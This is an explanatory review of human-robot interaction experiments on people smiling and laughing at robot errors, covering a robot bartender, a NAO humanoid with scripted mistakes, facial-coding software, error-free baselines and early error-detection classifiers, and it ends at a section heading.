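# Laughter and amusement when robots make mistakes: what human-robot interaction experiments recorded

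## What the experiments measure when someone laughs at a robot's mistake

Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people and robots work, talk and share space. The robots in their experiments make many mistakes, such as dropping things, interrupting, or asking for information that someone has already given them, and the people facing them often smile or laugh. Researchers have recorded these reactions for more than a decade, partly because they hope to build error detectors, programs that infer from a person's face, voice or movements that the robot has just made a mistake.

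*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who laughed during an experiment with a robot bartender. He had ordered his drink and was watching a companion order, but the robot did not understand the companion and kept asking for the order. The man smiled repeatedly, sometimes laughed aloud, and looked back and forth between his companion and the robot. Then the experimenter announced that the system had a fault. Within seconds, the man stopped smiling and kept looking at the experimenter, although the robot went on asking as before. This is only one man in one video, but his smile cannot have depended on the robot's action alone, because the robot did the same thing before and after the announcement.

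How often do robot errors draw positive-looking reactions, and can an error detector tell these from the smiles of someone who approves of what the robot did? "Positive-looking" describes how smiles and laughs appear, with no claim about what the person felt. A robot whose software treated every smile as praise would keep doing whatever made people laugh at it.

### Two types of error

The term "robot error" covers any robot behaviour that departs from what the person expected or asked for, whether or not the robot's designers would call it a fault. In their review of the field, *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) similarly let the people with a stake in an action make the final judgement of whether it succeeded.

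Giuliani and colleagues divided robots' mistakes into two types while reviewing 201 videos of robots at work. A social norm violation breaks the expected course of a social exchange, for example when a bartender robot confirms a drink order and then asks for it again. A technical failure looks to the person like a malfunction, as when a robot picks up an object and loses it while grasping. Norm violations often come from a bad plan that the robot carries out correctly, while technical failures usually come from errors in carrying out a sound plan.

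Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) concede in *To err is robot* that an expert might call all of these technical failures, but they sort errors by how a person would most likely perceive them. By that standard, the experimenter's announcement in the bar turned a norm violation into a technical failure, even though the robot had not changed.

### What a smile can accompany

Amusement means finding an event funny. Someone can be amused when a robot drops a cup and still know that it should have held on to it. Approval is the judgement that what the robot just did was right or wanted. Liking concerns the robot as a whole, so it can last however many mistakes the robot makes. People may also smile when they are uncomfortable or frustrated, without feeling any pleasure.

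Mirnig and colleagues have evidence that people can like a robot and find its mistakes funny while clearly recognising that it got things wrong. They programmed a small humanoid robot to make mistakes in front of 21 people and to behave flawlessly in front of 24 others. The people who met the faulty robot liked it more, rating it 4.30 on a five-point scale against 3.93 for the flawless one. In interviews, 15 of the 21 said they had noticed errors, and seven participants wanted the faulty behaviour changed. When the interviewer asked what people had thought of the mistakes, "funny" was among the answers. Participants gave their ratings after the whole session, though, so we can't tell from them what any single smile meant.

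At one point, the same robot told people to throw toy bricks on the floor. They laughed and shifted their gaze, which Mirnig and colleagues read as slight discomfort. Giuliani and colleagues suspect that many of the smiles in their videos came from frustration, because people are known to smile when frustrated, but the researchers had no reports from participants to check this against.

*Robot Humor*, a study by Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues of robots that laugh at themselves and at each other, also distinguishes humour, a cognitive process, from laughter, an activity that funny things often trigger. Laughter can accompany positive or negative emotions, so the number of laughs doesn't show how many things people found funny. Norm violations in particular may cause real amusement. Bremers and colleagues cite psychological work in which a person's embarrassment at breaking a convention draws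 amusement from onlookers rather than sympathy. Applying this to robots assumes that people react to machines much as they react to each other.

An error detector may still flag a robot's mistake correctly if it confuses amused, nervous and exasperated laughs, because each can accompany an error. It does have to distinguish them from approval, which means that the robot should carry on.

### Recording the reactions

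The older way to record a reaction is to have people watch the video and mark what they see. Coders differ, even about where an error begins. In the study by Giuliani and colleagues, two raters marked the error situations independently, then went back to any video on which they agreed less than 75%. One rater had tended to think like an engineer, while the other had looked at the social exchange. If a robot says it did not understand, the first rater would see a failure of speech recognition, but the second might see a polite question. They agreed to code everything from the participant's viewpoint. Smiles and other signals were coded in a later step.

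Other teams checked their coding less, or in a different way. A single author coded the reactions to the faulty humanoid, reasoning that the coding covered only objectively visible events. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, had two coders annotate ten of 101 sessions independently and then discuss their disagreements until they agreed completely. Agreement after discussion shows that two people can settle on a reading, but it is weaker evidence that a third person, coding alone, would find the same errors.

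The results come in units that do not convert into one another:

- **Counts per error situation.** Giuliani and colleagues counted 314 smiles in 578 error situations, about 0.54 each. This does not mean that people smiled in 54% of the situations, because one situation can contain several smiles.
- **Share of errors.** This is the percentage of errors that drew at least one smile.
- **Share of people.** This is the number of participants who smiled at such an event at least once.

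Suppose ten people each see four errors, for a total of 40. If one person smiles twice at every error and nobody else smiles, there are 0.2 smiles per error, 10% of the errors draw a smile, and 10% of the people smile. If everyone smiles once instead, the count rises only slightly, to 0.25 smiles per error, but 25% of the errors draw a smile and 100% of the people smile.

The newer method uses software to track the face. It builds on a system psychologists devised to describe expressions as numbered muscle movements, called action units (AUs). AU12 pulls up the lip corners and AU6 raises the cheeks, and together they make the usual smile. OpenFace, a free program used in several robot studies, estimates these movements from video. Cao and colleagues used version 2.2.0, which gives the presence of 18 action units and the intensity of 17, thirty times a second. These data record only the facial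 movements of a laugh, so its sound needs separate audio analysis.

How well the software does this depends heavily on the footage. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true movements detected and reaches 100 when both are perfect. Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFace 3.0*, reported scores of 60 and 62 for their new version on two standard collections of face videos, against 50 and 53 for OpenFace 2.0. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, later tested both versions on six collections. On one of the two that Hu and colleagues had used, the old version did better, scoring 70 against 28 for the new one. Across all six, the old version's scores ranged from 19 to 70 and the new one's from 7 to 73. These figures pool many action units, so they do not give the accuracy for AU12 alone, but they make it unsafe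 to assume that a program detects smiles as well in a robotics laboratory as it did in its developers' tests.

### Why a count needs a baseline

A high rate of smiling during errors shows little until one knows how often the same people smile while the robot works correctly. That second figure is the error-free baseline. Its role follows from Bayes' rule, with $E$ for an error and $S$ for a smile:

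$$\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(\text{no }E\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(S\mid \text{no }E)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{no }E)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of an error before anyone looks at the person's face. The fraction before it is the factor by which a smile multiplies those odds. If people smile during 60% of errors and 20% of comparable stretches without one, a smile triples the odds that the robot has erred. If they smile during 60% of both, a smile doesn't change the odds.

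Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed something close to the second case around a coffee-making robot in a university hallway. *Signal or 'Noise'* reports smiles at 60% of errors and, outside errors, in 62% of interactions. For laughter the figures were 35% and 33%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an interaction lasted more than five minutes on average and a first reaction to an error about nine seconds, so people had far more time to smile outside the errors. The figures show that smiling was common without any error, but not that it was equally frequent per minute.

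People smile for reasons that have little to do with how well the robot performs. *Human Smile Distinguishes between Collaborative and Solitary Tasks in Human-Robot Interaction*, a short 2015 study by Kirstein, Fischer and colleagues, is useful here because it did not set out to study errors. Thirty people assembled a wooden toolbox from six parts, which a two-armed robot handed to them. They had to work out for themselves how to instruct the robot. A hidden engineer controlled it. Researchers call this design Wizard of Oz when participants believe the robot is autonomous, as they usually do.

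Kirstein and colleagues counted 236 smiles while people dealt with the robot and 42 while they put the box together themselves. (The averages in their own table imply about 281 for the first figure, which would widen the gap.) They give no smiles per minute, so part of the difference may come from the length of the phases. The occasions are more telling than the totals:

| When people smiled | Participants, of 30 |
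|---|---|
| The robot did not react at first, and they could not find out how to instruct it | 19 |
| The robot was too slow | 17 |
| They made a mistake of their own in the assembly | 16 |
| The robot reacted to their movements for the first time | 11 |
| The robot did not react as they thought it would or should | 8 |
| The robot made a mistake, such as dropping a piece | 8 |

More people smiled at the robot's first sign of success than at its outright mistakes, and twice as many smiled at their own slips. Some participants may not have seen the robot drop anything, so the rows do not rank the events by how funny they were. But a detector that classified every smile as a sign of robot error would have raised false alarms at the first success and at the participants' own slips, and one that classified every smile as approval would have been wrong about the smiles at the dropped piece.

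Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to treat facial movements as signals that may correlate with failure, not as having fixed meanings. Testing for such a correlation requires recordings of people's reactions both when the robot fails and when it doesn't. Cahya, for example, used a method based on OpenFace to annotate the reactions of 50 people during a robot's deliberate errors and during its error-free work.

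### Scoring a detector, and deciding what counts as an error

Many detectors give each stretch of video a number, higher when an error seems more likely. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher number than a randomly chosen error-free stretch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. In one set of recorded conversations, users marked 27.2% of the exchanges as containing a mistake, so a program that never reported a mistake would be right 72.8% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

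Any such score also depends on who decided which parts of the interaction were errors. The simplest method is to use the experimenter's script, which shows when the programmed mistakes happen, but participants may not notice them. Participants did not recognise 11 of the 152 scripted errors that Mirnig and colleagues analysed. Ten of those were long silences that people waited out or were too busy to notice.

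Outside annotators can also mark unplanned errors, but their count depends on how an error is defined. The two coders working for Cao and colleagues found 414 errors when they looked for departures from the robot's designed behaviour, and 224 when they looked for errors from the user's perspective, which the team defined as moments when the user visibly interrupted to correct the robot. The second definition excludes mistakes that a user smiles at and lets pass, and a detector might take those smiles for approval.

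The remaining source is the user's own judgement. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies had relied on scripts and outside annotators. They had 40 people reply to each thing the robot said, then use a button to indicate whether the robot's words had been a mistake or out of place. This comes closest to measuring approval directly, because the person being filmed makes the judgement. The button may also change what the camera records, since people who can use it to complain have less need to show their displeasure on their faces.

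## 201 videos of robot bartenders, builders, direction-seekers and pupils

Giuliani and colleagues reviewed videos from five user studies carried out in Germany and Austria and kept only those in which the robot made at least one error. This left 201 videos of 137 people. Mirnig and colleagues later pointed out that the errors were unintentional.

Two of the five studies used a robot bartender with two industrial arms and a talking head, and together they supplied 129 of the videos. In *Two People Walk Into a Bar*, Foster, Gaschler and colleagues (2012) had 31 people order a drink three times, once alone, once with a second customer in view, and once together with a second customer. In *Comparing Task-Based and Socially Intelligent Behaviour in a Robot Bartender*, Giuliani, Petrick and colleagues put each of 40 people in a scene with two other customers. The extra customers in both studies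 were confederates, people who were in on the experiment.

Another 34 videos show a robot of the same build assembling wooden toys with one person at a time. In 27 videos from a trial in central Munich, a wheeled robot asks pedestrians for directions. Weiss, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) report in *The Interactive Urban Robot* that it interacted with about 100 passers-by during the trial. In the last 11 videos, people guide a small humanoid's body with their hands to teach it to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

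Much of the trouble at the bar came from poor speech recognition. The bartender's software discarded any speech it recognised with too little confidence, and the robot then asked again. In the three-customer study, it asked for orders an average of 7.1 times per session, when three requests would have been enough. In one session it asked 22 times.

The two raters first marked the errors from the participant's viewpoint. If the robot was about to pick up the wrong bottle, for example, the error started when the customer could see where the hand was going. They found 578 error situations, of which 427 were social norm violations and 151 were technical failures. The second step was to annotate what people did with their voices, heads, hands, faces and bodies during those situations. Giuliani and colleagues describe an agreement check for the first step but not for the second, so readers can't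 tell how consistently the coders recognised smiles.

### From totals to rates

The coders marked 314 smiles and 98 audible laughs. Smiling was the third most common signal, after sentences meant to move the task forward (487) and looks at the robot (434), and made up nearly two-thirds of all facial expressions. Nods and other gestures were less common and not much help in judging approval, though one might expect them to be clearer than smiles. People nodded 40 times, shook their heads 39 times and gave one thumbs up, all while the robot was getting something wrong.

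There were about 0.17 laughs and 0.54 smiles per error situation. Adding the two figures could count the same burst of laughter twice, because the coders listed laughter under speech and smiles under facial expressions.

Neither figure is a share of situations. The paper doesn't say how many situations contained a smile, but its averages and standard deviations set limits. If $X$ is the number of smiles in a situation, then

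$$P(X>0)\;\ge\;\frac{(E[X])^2}{E[X^2]}$$

where $E[X^2]$ is the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation. The more unevenly the smiles are spread, the larger $E[X^2]$ becomes and the fewer situations may have contained any. For smiles the average is about 0.52 and $E[X^2]$ about 1.25, so at least 22% of the situations contained one. (The published averages imply about 300 smiles, slightly fewer than the 314 in the overall count.) The upper limit is 54%, which would require every smile to have come in a different situation. The same calculation for laughter gives a range of 6% to 17%. Most errors, then, passed without anyone laughing aloud.

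None of these figures has an error-free baseline, because the coders annotated social signals only during the errors. The 578 errors lasted 18 seconds on average, or just under three hours in total, while the 272 interactions in the videos last a little over eight hours. The remaining five hours or so, in which the robots worked more or less correctly, could have provided a baseline. It would have been imperfect, since the team had left out every session that went smoothly throughout, and people may still be smiling about an error after it has ended.

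### Who was there to hear the laughter

What the data do allow is a comparison of some errors with others. Giuliani and colleagues made three such comparisons:

| Error situations | Number | Laughs per situation | Smiles per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter visible | 420 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Experimenter not visible | 158 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Group | 257 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Single user | 321 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
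| Technical failure | 151 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Social norm violation | 427 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The rounded figure of 0.01, with its standard deviation of 0.08, corresponds to exactly one audible laugh in 158 error situations.

The first two comparisons overlap, because people whose experimenter was out of sight were nearly always alone as well. The coders recorded no looks or remarks to a companion in any of those 158 situations. If all of them involved a single user, subtracting them from the 321 single-user situations leaves 163 in which one person faced the robot with an experimenter in view. The laughs and smiles can be subtracted in the same way:

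| Company | Situations | Laughs per situation | Smiles per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, experimenter hidden | 158 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Alone, experimenter in view | about 163 | about 0.09 | about 0.33 |
| With at least one companion | about 257 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Laughter rose at each step, but people on their own smiled slightly less with an experimenter in view than with nobody in view. The published difference in smiles (0.56 with a visible experimenter, 0.41 with a hidden one) therefore seems to come from the groups, all or nearly all of which had an experimenter in view.

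In ordinary life, too, people laugh far less when they are alone. The review *Robert Provine* credits Provine, a laughter researcher, with showing this through diaries in which people noted each time they laughed, smiled or talked. According to *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children*, the students who kept the diaries were over 30 times more likely to laugh in company than alone, and over six times more likely to smile. The robot videos show a similarly steep drop in laughter when people are alone, but a much smaller one in smiles.

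Most of the laughter was probably meant for the other people in the room. Giuliani and colleagues conclude that participants did not see the robot as a partner able to interpret smiles, laughs and nods. Participants in groups made 0.14 remarks to the robot per situation, compared with 0.01 for single users, so even these remarks, such as telling off a robot bartender, may have been meant mainly for companions.

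Alternatively, company may make the error itself funnier, or one person's laugh may set off another's. The counts can't separate people who were more amused from people who only showed it more. The pattern did appear again in the hallway study by Stiber and colleagues, where every member of every group reacted to the robot's errors but some people who came alone did not.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The experimenter was always hidden in the toy-building study, always in view in the bartender and teaching studies, and sometimes in view in the street trial, so the videos with a hidden experimenter come largely from one robot and one task. The builders had pieces on the table to attend to and may have had less to laugh at. "Alone" is also a loose description of people in the street trial, where bystanders watched the robot question others. The companions at the bar were confederates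 who had been through the scene many times. If they laughed or tried to keep a straight face, participants may have reacted to that too.

### Dropped bottles and repeated questions

People laughed about three times as often, and smiled about 1.5 times as often, per technical failure as per norm violation (the robot saying or doing the wrong thing at the wrong time). Norm violations still accounted for roughly two-thirds of the smiles because they were much more common.

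Malfunctions drew more laughs than norm violations, but this may be partly because the experimenter was in view more often during malfunctions. Nearly all the looks at objects occurred while the experimenter was hidden, and nearly all occurred during norm violations. This suggests that the toy-building errors, during which hardly anyone laughed, were mostly norm violations. If all 158 situations with a hidden experimenter were norm violations, excluding them would raise the rate for norm violations from 0.10 laughs to about 0.16, closing part of the gap to the 0.33 for malfunctions.

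Being in a group could account for much of the remaining difference between technical failures and norm violations. If every technical failure had happened in front of a group, the norm violations seen by groups would have drawn about 0.26 laughs and 0.74 smiles each. The difference in laughter would then be small, and the difference in smiles would reverse. This extreme case is unlikely to be fully true, since some lone users surely saw a technical failure. Still, the published averages don't rule out that being in a group, more than the type of error, produced most of the difference. The paper doesn't give the breakdown of error types by robot and group size that would settle the question.

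The significance tests don't help here because they treat the 578 error situations as separate observations, although only 137 people produced them. All three differences in laughter have p-values below 0.0001, but one person who laughs easily and meets a robot that often mishears speech can supply many of the data points. The difference in smiling between sessions with a visible experimenter and those with a hidden one (p = 0.034) might not be significant in an analysis that accounted for this.

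The man at the robot bar stopped smiling when the experimenter announced a system fault. On average, people smiled more during technical failures than during norm violations, so he might have been expected to smile more once he thought the error was technical. His gaze did match the averages. He kept looking at the experimenter after hearing the explanation, and people looked at the experimenter twice as often during technical failures as during norm violations (0.54 against 0.27).

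The averages and the episode may compare different things. The averages compare different kinds of event, such as a robot losing its grip on an object and a robot repeating a question. In the bar episode, the event stayed the same and only the explanation changed. People can see a bottle slip and be surprised by it, but an announced fault explains away something they were already laughing about.

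The announcement also interrupted whatever interaction the man was having with his companion, who was a confederate, since this was the three-customer study. His smiles stopped when the experimenter took his attention. This would fit the idea that he was smiling because he had company at least as well as the idea that norm violations are funny, but one man's reaction isn't enough to decide between them.

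### Testing the frustration reading

Giuliani and colleagues suspect that many of the smiles came from frustration. They rely on an experiment in which 90% of participants smiled while filling in a web form designed to frustrate them. That experiment shows that frustrated people often smile, but people may smile at a robot for other reasons.

The team also claims that technical failures frustrated people more than norm violations did. This claim is even weaker, because the main evidence for it is that people smiled more during technical failures. The team is assuming the link between smiles and frustration that the claim is supposed to support. The team adds that people looked to the experimenter for guidance during technical failures, but people can look for help, or for a reaction, without being frustrated.

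The questionnaires in the bartender studies provide some independent evidence of annoyance. In the three-customer study, people expected the robot's likeability to be 4.43 on a six-point scale, but rated it 3.70 after meeting it. The more often it had asked for orders, the less they liked it. In the earlier study, people gave lower ratings to single-customer orders that took the robot more turns to complete. People seem to have given lower ratings because they had to repeat their orders.

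But asking again for an order is a typical norm violation, the type of error that drew fewer smiles. If frustration were the main cause of smiling, one would expect this type to draw more. The argument isn't conclusive, because the number of requests includes the ordinary first ones and nobody compared ratings and smiles person by person. The people who smiled most at the bar may also have been the most annoyed. Still, the argument suggests that a rise in smiles is a poor measure of a rise in frustration.

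Laughter is even harder to explain as a sign of frustration. A person alone with a robot that keeps failing has good reason to be frustrated, yet participants laughed only once across all the situations where the experimenter was hidden. Frustration is a more believable explanation for the quiet smiles in those situations (0.41 per situation), since nobody was there to share a joke with, but private amusement would explain them too. The videos support the claim that some smiles probably came from frustration, but they give no way to estimate how many.

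### Errors that drew no reaction

The same team also examined how often and how quickly people reacted in these 201 videos. Participants showed social signals in 49.3% of the error situations. In the other half, a program watching the person would have had no signal to detect. If both analyses counted the same signals, this lowers the upper limit for smiling from 54% of situations to 49%.

People reacted to norm violations more often than to technical failures, but they smiled and laughed more times per technical failure. This may be because many technical failures drew no reaction while a few drew many smiles and laughs. The laughter data fit this explanation, since the standard deviation for technical failures, 1.02, is three times the average. If so, an error detector based on laughter would catch a few malfunctions and miss most of the others.

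Participants also showed more signals when the robot failed to respond, and fewer when it was carrying out part of its task. On average they took 1.64 seconds to show a signal after a robot action, but 4.39 seconds when a task action went wrong during execution. This is probably because an arm moving towards a bottle looks fine at first. The bartender needed about 20 seconds to fetch and hand over a drink, and for part of that time a customer couldn't have known it would be the wrong one. A detector that checked the customer's face only during the first two or three seconds of the movement would often stop before the customer had noticed anything wrong.

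## A small humanoid robot programmed to make eight mistakes

In the bartender videos, the type of error varied with the company people were in, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Mirnig and colleagues, most of whom had worked on those videos, then ran an experiment in which they chose the errors and no participant had a companion.

The robot was a NAO, a small humanoid, standing on a desk about 1.5 metres from the participant. A researcher behind a bookshelf controlled it in a Wizard of Oz design, while another ran the video recording. Some participants turned or spoke to the researchers when something went wrong. The 45 participants were mostly students with little experience of robots.

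For about three and a half minutes, the robot asked ten questions, mostly about robots. It then spent about eight minutes setting ten tasks with LEGO bricks. The opening questions and tasks never contained an error, and the rest came in random order. In the error condition, which 21 people took part in, four of the questions and four of the tasks went wrong. The recording equipment failed for two of these people, leaving 19 people and 152 errors to analyse:

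| What the robot did | Type | People who noticed, of 19 | Signals per person who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: stayed silent for 15 seconds | Norm violation | 16 | 1.69 |
| Interview: spoke after 2.5 seconds, cutting off the answer | Norm violation | 18 | 1.44 |
| Interview: broke off in the middle of a word | Technical failure | 19 | 0.95 |
| Interview: repeated a question six times | Technical failure | 19 | 1.63 |
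| LEGO: told the person to throw three blocks on the floor | Norm violation | 19 | 1.16 |
| LEGO: stayed silent for 15 seconds | Norm violation | 12 | 1.00 |
| LEGO: got stuck on the word "yellow" | Technical failure | 19 | 2.00 |
| LEGO: tried to grasp an object and failed | Technical failure | 19 | 2.63 |

The averages in the last column must leave out people who missed the error, because they add up to the published totals only if those people are excluded. The failed grasp drew the most signals, but it probably also gave people the most time to react. Participants held out a face they had made from bricks and told the robot to grasp it about four times on average.

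### Fifty-nine smiles and laughs

The coder counted only signals that people aimed at the robot and discarded ambiguous ones. Of the 224 signals, 69 were gaze shifts and 59 fell into a single category for smiles and laughs. The rest were speech, body movements, head movements and other facial expressions.

People reacted to 122 of the 152 errors (80%), compared with 49.3% in the videos. Mirnig and colleagues suggest that people who meet eight errors in about twelve minutes come to expect more errors, and that the robot's small size may also have mattered. A simpler explanation is that most of these errors were hard to miss. Repeating a question six times is more clearly a mistake than starting to reach for the wrong bottle.

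Positive-looking reactions were no more common than in the videos, though. Participants smiled or laughed 0.39 times per error, close to the 0.42 for single users in the videos (0.37 smiles and 0.05 laughs). The similarity may be partly chance, because the two studies used different coding rules.

Most of the 19 people smiled or laughed during at least one error. The calculation that set a lower limit for smiling in the videos, applied to people instead of error situations, shows that at least 15 did so during a technical failure and at least 12 during a norm violation.

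### Why the error types drew equal amusement, or seemed to

People smiled or laughed 29 times during norm violations and 30 times during technical failures (p = 0.94). Every other kind of signal was more common during technical failures, with 107 against 58 in total. A detector could perhaps have distinguished the two types of mistake by the extra glances and movements, but not by the smiles or laughter.

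Among the errors that people noticed, the rate is slightly higher for norm violations (0.45 per error) than for technical failures (0.39). Giuliani and colleagues had found the opposite in the videos, where people smiled or laughed 1.02 times per technical failure and 0.56 times per norm violation.

Chance alone does not explain the change well, even with only 19 people. At the ratio seen in the videos, people would have smiled or laughed an average of about 1.2 more times during the four technical failures than during the four norm violations. The actual difference was 0.05. If each person's two counts were unrelated, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.7 fewer to 0.8 more. A moderate difference between the types is still possible, but one as large as in the videos is unlikely under this study's coding rules.

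Those rules may have hidden part of the difference. Mirnig and colleagues left out signals aimed at the experimenters, such as remarks and turns of the head. People in the videos had looked at the experimenter twice as often during technical failures as during norm violations. If they also shared their laughter with the experimenter, this rule would have removed more laughs from the technical failures than from the norm violations. It would have to have removed about 23 more to account for the whole gap. That is a lot for 19 people whose experimenters sat behind a bookshelf, but the paper doesn't report how many signals the coder left out.

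The coding also combined smiles with laughter. In the videos, laughter had differed much more between error types than smiles had, so the coding here could have missed a shift from smiling to laughing aloud.

The absence of companions is a more likely explanation. The difference shrank when everyone faced the robot without a companion, as it should if technical failures in the videos drew more laughter mainly because groups saw more of them.

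The errors also differed. At the bar, a typical norm violation was a repeated question, which customers may have found tedious. In this experiment, one of the four norm violations was an order to throw things on the floor. Because the category includes such different errors, there is little reason to expect a fixed rate of laughter across it.

### The order to throw the blocks

People in the flawless condition got a sorting task at this point, while the robot told people in the error condition to throw three blocks on the floor at once. Mirnig and colleagues took the idea from an experiment by Salem and colleagues, whose robot asked people to do things such as throw someone's personal mail in a bin. Those participants complied as long as the action could be undone.

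Of the 19 people on video, 17 threw the blocks. The other two bent down and placed them on the floor, and nobody refused. The team took most people's laughs and glances as a sign that they felt slightly uncomfortable and knew the robot had departed from the expected course of the exchange.

People had followed several ordinary instructions from the same robot, so a glance and a laugh at this one suggest that they found it odd. It is harder to tell whether they were uncomfortable. Some may have enjoyed being told to make a mess, and the interviewer didn't ask about this request in particular. The two people who put the blocks down gently give a small hint of unease, because they avoided the part of the order that was rude or might break something.

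A person can laugh at an order they find absurd and carry it out without thinking the robot was right to give it. Compliance is weak evidence of approval here, because these people had come to a laboratory to follow a robot's instructions and could easily pick up the blocks again. If a program classified laughter as approval, their compliance would seem to confirm that classification even if they disapproved of the order.

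The opposite rule, that a laugh means an error, would have worked in this case. How well it would have worked across the whole session is unknown, because Mirnig and colleagues coded social signals only in the error condition and reported them only for the errors. They could have drawn an error-free baseline from the 24 people in the flawless condition, who answered the same questions in the same room, or from the twelve questions and tasks that went as planned in each session with the faulty robot.

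There is some reason to think people would have smiled during those as well. When the robot asked them to show their current emotion with bricks, most people made a happy face, with no apparent difference between the conditions. Most had never interacted with a robot before, and Mirnig and colleagues suspect that the novelty captivated some of them. People captivated by a new robot may smile at it whether or not it makes mistakes.

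### Liking the robot, and wanting it fixed

Mirnig and colleagues predicted that people would like the faulty robot more, and participants did (4.30 against 3.93, p = 0.044). They based this prediction on the Pratfall Effect, a finding by the psychologist Elliot Aronson and colleagues that people who seem superior become more attractive when they blunder. Films and news reports often present robots as flawless, so the team reasoned that mistakes would make a robot seem less distant and more human.

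Their other ratings don't fit this explanation well. They did not rate the faulty robot as more human-like; it scored 1.97, against 2.33 for the flawless one, a difference that could be chance. They also did not see the flawless robot as superior, since they rated its intelligence at 3.23 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. Perhaps a robot that shouts "yellow" over and over is just more entertaining than one that works through a list of questions.

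The liking result is also fairly fragile. The team tested three ratings, and the p-value of 0.044 is above the threshold of about 0.017 set by the usual correction for three tests. The result has some support, because the team had predicted its direction and Ragni and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier. Participants in that study competed against a robot at reasoning and memory tasks and enjoyed it more when the robot made errors. They also rated that robot as less competent, less reliable and less intelligent, and did worse at the tasks themselves.

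In the closing interview, a researcher asked the 21 people who had met the faulty robot what they thought when it made a mistake. Ten gave positive answers and seven gave negative ones. Some positive answers described the errors, for example as "funny", and others described the robot. One person was glad the robot hadn't made the mistake look like the participant's fault. Another didn't like it any less because of its mistakes, and a third said a robot that never made mistakes would have been frighteningly human. Those who answered negatively found the errors unpleasant or confusing, or thought they had done something wrong themselves.

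None of the positive answers quoted in the paper amounts to approval of an error. The seven people who wanted to change the faulty behaviour asked, for example, for the robot to stop looping or give people time to answer. The robot had asked participants in both conditions which skills a robot should have, and eight wanted a robot that did as told, worked reliably or made no mistakes.

Someone might give the robot five out of five for likability and still want it to stop saying "yellow". A designer who relied only on the likability scores would choose the faulty version, even though a third of the people who met it had asked for its faulty behaviour to be removed.

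The ratings don't help explain the smiles either, because Mirnig and colleagues don't report whether the people who smiled most at the errors also liked the robot most.

### An early detector that watched heads and shoulders

In *Head and shoulders* (2017), Trung, Giuliani and colleagues trained programs to detect robot errors from how people moved. Loureiro, who reviews the method in a master's thesis, reports that the team had found no earlier work by human-robot interaction researchers on detecting errors automatically.

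The researchers filmed participants with a Kinect, a camera that records depth and colour and comes with software for tracking a person's body and face. They used its output to compute six sets of features describing participants' movements and how these changed over time. The recordings came to 237,998 frames at 25 frames per second, or about two hours and 39 minutes. Errors took up 16.52% of the frames, or about 26 minutes.

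Trung and colleagues compared three standard methods:

- **A rule learner** derives if-then rules from the labelled frames.
- **A k-nearest neighbour classifier** looks up the stored frames most similar to a new one and gives it their label.
- **A naive Bayes classifier** works out how typical each measurement is of error frames and of error-free frames, then combines the results as if the measurements were independent.

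The researchers tested each method in two ways. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the program on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth, to represent a robot that had met the person before. To represent a robot facing a stranger, they trained the program without one person's data and then tested it on that data.

Loureiro reports that the rule learner and the nearest-neighbour method scored above 90% with familiar people. Both did poorly with strangers, for whom naive Bayes did best. The team attributed the drop to people differing in the signals they show.

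The score for familiar people is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never reported an error would have classified 83.5% of the frames correctly. People also hardly move in the twenty-fifth of a second between consecutive frames. If the cross-validation assigned frames to the ten parts at random, as is common, the nearest-neighbour method could often have succeeded by finding an almost identical frame from the same moment. The test with strangers avoids this problem and is closer to what a robot in a bar or a street would face. *Why the face?*, a 2025 study of bystanders' reactions, also tested its models on new participants.

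The programs did worst on norm violations, perhaps because people moved less during them. Mirnig and colleagues coded 31 head and body movements during technical failures and only 13 during norm violations. In two of the norm violations, the robot did nothing for 15 seconds, during which people waiting patiently would look much as they do when listening.

The two papers probably share at least some recordings. All six researchers who reported the NAO experiment also worked on the detector, and Loureiro describes the detector's data as coming from an interview and a LEGO construction task with a robot that made social and technical errors. However, at an average of just under twelve minutes per session, the detector's frames would fill only about 13 sessions, while 21 people met the faulty robot. The Kinect may have lost track of some people, or the team may have used only some of the sessions.

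The detector made no explicit use of smiles. Loureiro notes that Trung and colleagues left smiles and laughter to future work. This meant a smile could not be misread as approval, but it also left out what had been the second most common reaction to the NAO's errors. A hearty laugh moves the head and shoulders, so the detector may have picked up some amusement indirectly.

Loureiro's later *Detecting Interaction Failures through Emotional Feedback and Robot Context* added facial data. It used recordings of people playing a block-building game with Vizzy, a humanoid robot on wheels. In its bad mood, Vizzy insulted the players and knocked down what they had built. A program that used only head and gaze data was 57.21% accurate at detecting errors and sorting them by type. Adding facial action units, estimated emotions and the robot's recent actions raised accuracy to 72.77%. Because these were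 all added together, the gain can't be credited to the facial data alone.

The labels also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Loureiro marked an error as beginning when the player visibly reacted and ending when the reaction faded, so the program never had to detect an error that drew no visible reaction. *Human's Social Signals during Error Situations in Human-Robot Interaction* reports good results for strangers as well, but its classifiers used signals that people had annotated by hand, which a robot in use would not have.

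The Vizzy experiment also gave an early example of how a program can misread a smile. Loureiro's software estimated happiness by averaging AU12 and AU6, the two facial movements of the usual smile. Loureiro noticed a spike in this "happiness" score, apparently during the robot's errors, which included insulting players and wrecking their work.

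## Joint work, laundry sorting and medical item retrieval: comparing errors with correct performance

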